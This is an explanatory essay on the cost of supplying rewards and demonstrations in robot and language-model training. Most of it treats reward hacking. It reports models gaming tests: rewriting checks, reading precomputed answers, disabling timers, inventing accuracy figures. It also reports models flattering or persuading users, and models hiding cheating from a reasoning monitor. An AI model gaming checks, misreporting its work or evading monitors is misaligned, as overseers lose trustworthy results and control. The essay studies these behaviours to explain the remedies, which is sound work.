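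### What the reward label leaves out

Marking an attempt as a success takes a person a few seconds, but the attempt itself requires a robot, a place to work and usually somebody nearby. Physical Intelligence's two-hour training run with the Ethernet plug produced only 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the other 105 minutes, and would have done so even if nobody had needed to supply a reward.

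Engineers sometimes change a task to make it easier to reset. Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted once it was fully in its slot but before the lock closed, so the robot could pull it out and try again. They also occasionally put the card back in a holder and had the robot pick it up again, so the policy would practise with different grips. Making an espresso drink can't be undone, so every attempt uses up coffee, water and a clean cup. A robot that practises folding shirts needs them returned to a heap after each attempt.

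Supervision is necessary even when nothing goes wrong. Zheng counts all six hours as work, although for most of that time the supervisor did not have to intervene. HIL-SERL needs someone to watch closely enough to notice when the robot is stuck. Amin and colleagues list marking, corrections and resets as the three parts of their system that still depend on people.

Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Random movements early in training can bend the pins of a computer part or strip the gears of a motor. For this reason, Luo and colleagues put a controller between the policy and the arm to limit how hard the robot could press. They report that the motherboard still worked after all the training. The controller also took engineering time and would need changes for another robot.

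Like the robot's own attempts, demonstrations require an operator to reset the scene, and the robot wears out just as fast under remote control. But nearly every demonstration succeeds, while most attempts by a policy early in training fail. Once the policy is good enough, its own attempts take less human time than demonstrations, because one person can watch several robots and step in only occasionally.

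### Why simulation helps walking more than folding

A simulator removes most of these problems, since falls do no damage and resets are automatic. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on a single graphics processor, by running thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. The policy also worked on a real robot.

Walking is well suited to simulation because the robot's most important parts are rigid and have known dimensions. The manufacturer can supply the weight of each leg and the strength of each motor. The ground is less predictable, but engineers can vary its slipperiness and slope during training until the policy can handle a wide range of conditions. The robot often doesn't need a camera, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images. The reward formula can use the robot's speed and posture,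 but demonstrations are hard to obtain because a person would have to control a dozen joints quickly enough to keep the robot from falling.

Nearly all of this is reversed for folding a shirt. Cloth can take on countless shapes, and how it moves depends on its thickness, stretch and friction with itself. The flattened boxes in Amin's experiments sometimes stuck together, so the robot picked up two at once. A simulator would have to reproduce this for the robot to practise separating them. In a cluttered drawer, a small error in the simulated friction between two objects can change whether one slips. The simulated camera images must also look realistic. Somebody still has to write a reward formula for a neatly folded shirt, whereas a person can show how to fold one in about a minute.

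Rigid household objects lie in between. Adding simulated attempts to Zheng's 300 demonstrations raised one VLA's success rate from 32.8% to 45.2%, while adding real attempts raised it to 80.0%. A second VLA gained much more from the simulated attempts, which raised its success rate from 9.2% to 41.2%, while real attempts raised it to 49.6%. Both VLAs did best with simulated and real attempts together. These figures understate how much simulation helped, because the program that collected the real attempts was first trained in simulation.

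A network can also learn to predict what the robot's camera will see next, so nobody has to write a simulator by hand. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from such a *world model* raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1%. The tasks included handling a laptop and a cup. World models reduce the number of real attempts needed, but the network must first learn from recordings of some, and its predictions may be wrong for movements unlike any in those recordings.

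The following table compares the cost of reaching good performance, including the attempts as well as the answers.

| Task | Cheaper kind of answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | The final result of each game | The rules determine the winner, and a program can play millions of games. Human games are also free, but imitating them produces a weaker player. |
| Building a house in Minecraft | Recorded play, followed by comparisons | The game gives no score for a good house. Many people can build one, and even more can pick the better of two. |
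| Walking on four legs | A reward formula in simulation | Speed and balance are easy to calculate and falls do no damage, while few people could control all the joints at once. |
| Folding a shirt with a real robot | Demonstrations at first, then marks for success or failure | Random movements almost never fold a shirt. Once the robot often succeeds, marking its attempts takes less work than recording more demonstrations. |

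## When does a cheap reward mislead the learner?

A flawed reward usually does more damage than a flawed demonstration. If 1% of the recorded answers are bad, a model that imitates them gives a bad answer about 1% of the time. But a model trained on a reward that scores those bad answers too highly may end up giving only bad answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. They also call it *over-optimisation* when the reward comes from a reward model and true quality falls while the predicted reward keeps rising.

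### Three ways to answer a question

Suppose a language model can answer a hard question carefully, answer it hastily, or bluff by making up something that sounds expert. A careful answer is really worth 1, a hasty one 0.5 and a bluff 0. The reward model scores the careful and hasty answers correctly but gives a bluff 1.5. In the demonstrations, people answered carefully 70% of the time, answered hastily 29% and bluffed 1%.

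An imitator that learns these shares has an average true quality of 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85. Now let reinforcement learning start from this imitator, with the penalty for drifting away from it that OpenAI's teams used. The best policy gives each kind of answer a probability proportional to

(its share in the demonstrations) × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Careful | Hasty | Bluff | Average score | True quality |
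|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reward, β = 0.2 | 83% | 3% | 14% | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 32% | 0.1% | 68% | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| Reward, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0 |

The reward improves the model when the penalty is strong, because careful answers replace hasty ones, but bluffs take over when the penalty is weaker. The average score rises all the way down the table, so an engineer who watched only the score would think training was going well.

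Bluffs can mislead the learner even if they are rare at the start. If 1% of answers are bluffs and the model writes 64 answers to a question, the chance that at least one is a bluff is 1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%, and its high score makes the next bluff more likely. An error that makes a score too low does much less harm. If the reward model gave hasty answers 0 instead of 0.5, the learner would only have another reason to avoid them.

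### The same pattern in a real experiment

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure both the reward and the true result. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It can edit two program files, one for its answer and one that checks the answer. The reward is 1 if the check passes, so a model can earn it by solving the puzzle, by changing the target, or by rewriting the check so that it always passes.

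OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 demonstrations and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the answers that passed the check, and 1.2% of these were cheats. Models trained to imitate these answers almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised the cheating rate in several models. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating 96% of the time when it always picked its most likely token, and 85% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

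This doesn't happen to every model. Without the demonstrations, only two of eight models learned to cheat from the reward. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 hardly cheated even after seeing the demonstrations. The Qwen model that cheated most copied its teacher's method and rewrote the check, while a smaller Qwen model that had seen no demonstrations changed the target.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

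Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure systematically how true quality rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on the labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

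They used reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The gain in true quality fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was slower. Reward models trained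 on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. We should then expect half of a high score's lead over the average to be luck, so training improves quality less than the scores suggest, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

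Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits direct methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can begin to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M, to the picture. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

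√min(log M, K),

where K is the divergence that the engineers allow (the d² of the earlier curves). They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √log M accounted for 99% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M accounted for 57%. (A curve in log M did almost as well.)

Extra judgements therefore help very little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. At two minutes per comparison, as for OpenAI's Reddit summaries, the labour would rise from 20 hours to 10,000. These numbers are rough because the formula gives only the general rate of growth and no people took part in the experiment.

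### When the judges are wrong

In these experiments the judge was right by definition. Human judges can also approve of the wrong thing, and then even a perfect reward model will reproduce their mistake. For example, OpenAI's simulated hand hovered between an object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This was much easier than closing several fingers around it, and it earned the same approval.

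More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding depth lines, but somebody first had to notice that the hand was hovering. Imitating real grasps would not have trained the learner to hover, though few people could have operated the hand well enough to record any.

People may approve of a language model's answer because it is pleasant or sounds confident. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which take almost no effort to give, and believed that this had weakened another reward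 that limited flattery.

Human approval can also reward a model for being persuasive. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to difficult questions. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24% for questions about a long text and 18% for programming problems.

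Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers among the usual signs of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and drift but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Some biases in a reward model are hard to foresee. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case published by OpenAI. The company built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned them more and more. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of these models' answers, and the new models learned to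 do the same by imitation.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A learner can often pass a unit test without solving the problem, even though flattery has no effect on the test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes a task that required OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring code had already worked out, and disabled the function that measured its speed.

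METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. In a test with 20 runs per instruction, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with the original instructions and after researchers added "Please do not cheat". The model earned no reward in these tests, so METR takes the behaviour as a sign of what o3 learned from reward in training.

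*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. In one case, a model that was supposed to train a classifier made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning. The rest of their training also differed, and each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the reward caused the difference.

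Cheating remained common in 2026. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution for 63% of the problems it solved on a software test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July.

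Cheating also makes models hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the safety company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, so developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal. But low rates on standard tasks may not carry over to difficult ones. Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on the ordinary tasks cheated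 more on harder versions. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating over time in Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the cheating had merely moved to harder problems.

Learning to exploit a faulty test can also affect a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that exploiting the test was acceptable greatly reduced these effects, though researchers don't fully understand why.

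### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, because this needs no new judgements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, a penalty on drift had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. To find the best stopping point, engineers still need judgements that they trust more than the reward model, since the reward model's scores don't peak.

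Another option is to collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, which worked for Christiano's and Ibarz's learners. Gao and colleagues use their curve to predict the benefit for language models. If engineers divide the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, true quality rises by an extra

b × d × log k.

Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × d, and going from two to four adds the same amount, but each doubling of the rounds also doubles the number of comparisons. A round as large as OpenAI's collection for Reddit summaries would take over 2,000 hours. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New comparisons also don't help if the judges are fooled.

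Combining several reward models can partly correct their individual errors. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several. If three reward models give the bluff scores of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.9, so a careful answer again scores higher. Using the lowest score would be safer still. Using several models multiplies the computing but not the human work. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of how well it works. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that cautious use of several models almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that it only reduced reward hacking, because reward models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

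For tasks with automatic checks, stricter checks have the best measured results. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for instance by removing a file that contained the answers. Cheating fell 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. Engineers have to do this for every kind of task, and may have to repeat it. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, where their agents could find solutions, the agents tried other commands.

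AI can also help the judges. In 2024 OpenAI gave code reviewers CriticGPT, a model that points out errors, and they outperformed reviewers without it 60% of the time, a modest gain over the 50% expected by chance. CriticGPT also sometimes reported errors that didn't exist. When METR compared an AI monitor with a search for suspiciously high scores, the monitor found four of the five confirmed cases of cheating and the search found three. Both raised so many false alarms that people had to review every flagged run.

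Human review of flagged attempts should count as part of the work of providing the reward. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts each, and a monitor flags 2% of the attempts. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged attempt, the review takes about 213 hours, even though running the original tests takes almost no effort.

The developer might save this time by automatically penalising every attempt the monitor flags. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI researchers observed this when they trained models against a monitor that read the models' reasoning. The models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. METR recommends using the monitor to find faults in the test and then fixing them.

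### What imitation gets wrong

Imitation avoids these problems only to the extent that the expert is good. The *Countdown-Code* students learned to cheat from a capable teacher that cheated when it was stuck. A model trained by supervised learning can also pick up a shortcut that no teacher intended. Rogero describes a program trained to identify pneumonia from X-rays that partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

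Imitation training also won't make a perfect imitator better than its expert. In the example with three kinds of answers, the average logarithmic loss on the demonstrations is 0.65 when the model matches the people's shares of 70% careful answers, 29% hasty ones and 1% bluffs. If the model gave 90% careful answers, 9% hasty ones and 1% bluffs, its answers would be better, but the loss would rise to 0.82. Training would therefore push it back towards more hasty answers.

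An imitator can do somewhat better than its teachers by always choosing their most common behaviour. If they usually answer carefully but sometimes bluff, it will answer carefully every time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 by favouring its most likely moves. This works when different players make different mistakes, so that the good move is still the most common one. If most of them make the same mistake, the imitator will make it every time.

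To do better than the expert, a learner needs some way to tell which behaviour is better. Developers often have a model write many answers and then train on the best, but they need a way to pick them. Khalifa and colleagues used the puzzle's own check to filter o4-mini's demonstrations, and every cheat that later spread through their models had passed that check.
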